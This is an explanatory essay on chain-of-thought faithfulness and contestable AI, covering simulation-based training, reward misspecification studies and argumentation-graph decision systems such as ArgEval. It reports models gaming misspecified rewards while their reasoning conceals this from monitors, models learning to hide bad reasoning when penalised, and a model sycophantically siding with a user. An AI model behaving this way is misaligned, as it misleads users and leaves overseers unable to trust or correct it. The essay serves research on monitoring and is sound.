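In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model by rewarding its chain of thought if another model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the first model will answer a slightly different question.

In their main test, Hase and Potts add a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction correct. They then train the model towards the successful versions and away from the failed ones. Rewriting achieved in about two hours a result that took more than ten hours with ordinary reinforcement learning.

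On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially detected 12 percent of the cases where the cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The method also worked for persuasive cues that the model had not seen in training, but it mostly failed for cues that argued against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. A score combining detection and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 percent for persuasive cues, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues that argued against an answer.

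In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without citing her opinion as an influence in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still agreed with her. Its reasoning identified the error, but it had no incentive to correct the answer. The admission gives a critic a strong reason to object, although the answer is no better than it was before training.

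Hase and Potts say they are neutral about what counts as good evidence. A model can keep deferring to imaginary professors, as long as its reasoning shows that it does. The reward is therefore for predicting the model, whether its answer is right or wrong, rather than for detecting its errors.

Sometimes the same explanation lets a reader both predict a model's answers and detect its errors. Suppose a model calculates yearly costs by multiplying monthly payments by 11. If it writes that it multiplies by 11, a reader can predict its other answers and see the mistake, but the reader can do neither if it writes that it multiplies by the number of months in a year.

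In the case of the refused loan, an explanation that gives the lender's formula would let a simulator predict the decision for any other set of figures, but it wouldn't show the applicant an error in her own. The simulator already has her record, so an explanation scores no higher for stating that her debt is 12. The applicant doesn't have the record, and she needs that figure to check whether it is right.

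Hase and Potts also tested ordinary variations on questions, without cues. They kept only those where the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, which should include many of the model's real mistakes. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from the model answering more consistently, not from better reasoning text. Training a model to reveal a known kind of influence is evidently much easier than training it to reveal any mistake it may have made.

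### What ordinary rewards do to the chain of thought

Developers usually train reasoning models to produce good answers, and this can affect the reasoning text too. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when the reward conflicts with the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two equally good responses but was rewarded more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, it was rewarded only if its program passed some of the tests and failed others.

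The models learned to do what the reward favoured in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for models trained with a proper reward. Their reasoning usually did not show it. For example, a model would plan carefully to stay within the word limit and then write an answer three times as long. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the violations. A more capable monitor did only slightly better than a weak one, because the information it needed was not in the text.

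Nobody had penalised these models for what they wrote in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising visibly bad reasoning can do further harm by teaching a model to hide it and keep misbehaving. OpenAI has also graded some chains of thought by accident, and after investigating, it concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence mostly but not completely reassuring.

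Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward favours and teach the model to write it down. They collect answers from throughout a training run and select the questions where rewards varied most. A language model then proposes eight descriptions of what the high-scoring answers have in common, and they keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward. Finally, they retrain the model from the beginning. They give it the description for half of its attempts, but it learns to produce the resulting reasoning without the description.

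After this training, the monitor flagged 85 percent of the violations. On the coding task, for instance, a model wrote that it needed to produce a faulty solution. But the models still broke their instructions in 79 percent of cases, and the monitor raised more false alarms, including some about models that had learned from a proper reward. The average score on Yan and Hewitt's main combined measure of detection and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.13 to 0.37.

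A developer who reads that a reward favours Gemini "regardless of response quality" would do better to fix the reward than to train the model to disclose the bias. The descriptions of rewards may therefore be more valuable than the training. The training is useful when fixing the reward is impractical or when nobody reads every description.

### Decisions computed from arguments

These methods try to make a model's text more useful without changing how the model decides. Some researchers instead design systems in which the explanation is the calculation that produces the decision. They represent a decision as a graph of arguments that support or attack it. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 for how strong it is by itself.

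Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a standard rule to compute how strong each argument is once the others have had their effect. If an argument's supporters have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

and the attackers combine in the same way into a. An argument with base score b then has the final strength

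b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a, and b − b(a − s) if a > s.

Suppose the lender in the refused loan example uses such a graph and turns down an applicant when the argument for refusal has a strength above 0.5. The base scores here are invented.

| Argument | Base score | Strength before the objection | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender should refuse the loan | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.335 |
| Supporting refusal: a debt of 12 is too high for an income of 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
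| Attacking refusal: she has a steady job | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attacking the debt argument: she owes only 7 | 0.90 | absent | 0.90 |

At first, the strength of the case for refusal is 0.50 + 0.50 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.65, so the lender refuses her. She then objects that she owes only 7. This reduces the debt argument to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.07, which is weaker than the argument about her job. The case for refusal falls to 0.50 − 0.50 × (0.40 − 0.07) = 0.335, and she gets the loan.

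She can see from the graph where to direct her objection and exactly what it would change. This only works if the arguments are specific, because an argument as vague as the lender's original letter would give her no reason to mention the 7.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* argues that a contestable system needs four things: explanations, a source of grounds for objecting, a way for the two sides to interact, and a way to correct the problem. In its example, a lender rejects applicants without continuous employment and counts parental leave as a break. An applicant can do less if she learns only that career breaks counted against her than if she sees the rule and can object to how it treats parents. The lender could then add an exception, which would also help later applicants.

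### ArgEval

Dejl and colleagues built ArgEval, a system that allows such lasting corrections, and applied it to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the medical guidelines and builds a general graph for each treatment, with conditions for when each argument applies. The model then extracts the relevant facts from a description of a particular patient, and software removes the arguments that don't apply and uses the rule above to compute a score for the treatment.

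They tested it on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, using labels from an algorithm that a cancer specialist had helped to design. For one patient, the system ranked a long course of radiotherapy and surgery too high. The researchers lowered the scores of some arguments for the radiotherapy and raised the scores of those against it. They also clarified two definitions, because the language model had not taken into account that surgeons should not operate on a tumour in the thalamus. These corrections raised the share of scores matching the labels from 0.80 to 0.88 across all patients.

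The increase is encouraging, but the measure is lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978, so this leniency doesn't account for all of the improvement. But the people who made the corrections had designed the system and knew the right answers. Dejl and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

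### Whether to trust the arguments and weights

An argument graph is faithful by construction because the system computes its decision from the graph, but the graph's contents can still be false. Dejl and colleagues let language models write the arguments and choose their base scores, and the graph does not show why one argument gets 0.7 and another 0.4.

Across two language models and eight versions of the system, the share of matching scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Versions in which the language model also gave each treatment a starting score did especially badly, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. Asking the language models for a score without any graph gave 0.86 and 0.88. The best graphs were about as accurate as the plain models and much easier to challenge, but a careless choice of settings could reduce accuracy by almost half.

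Small differences in the base scores can also decide a case. In the loan example, the applicant's objection succeeds only if its score is above about 0.43. If a language model rated bank statements as weak evidence and gave the objection 0.40, the debt argument would keep a strength of 0.42, the case for refusal would come to 0.51, and she would be refused despite being right about her debt. A language model can also more than double the effect of a weak point by stating it in three ways, because three arguments with a strength of 0.3 combine to 0.66.

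A critic can see these problems in the graph, which is an advantage over a model whose weights are hidden in millions of parameters. She can check a debt of 7 against a bank statement, but no document shows whether an argument deserves 0.7 or 0.6. She also has to notice missing arguments, and people are poor at spotting omissions.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, offer a method for adjusting graphs in which the links between arguments also have weights. The method calculates how sensitive the result is to each link and changes the weights step by step until it reaches a desired outcome. Yin and colleagues found that it worked well on artificial graphs. It suits a film recommender, where users are entitled to decide how much the acting matters to them. It doesn't suit a loan decision, where the weights need a justification beyond producing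 the outcome the applicant wants. Before the applicant's objection, reducing the weight of the link between the debt argument and refusal from 1 to 0.57 would be enough to remove the case for refusal, but that is no reason to think debts should count for less.

Corrections to a shared graph also affect other people. If the lender replaces 12 with 7 in one applicant's record, only her decision changes, and a bank statement is enough evidence. If the lender lowers the score of the debt argument for everyone because she complained, it may approve many applicants who cannot repay. A lender could reasonably review the graph after any plausible objection, but should test a proposed change on many past cases before adopting it.
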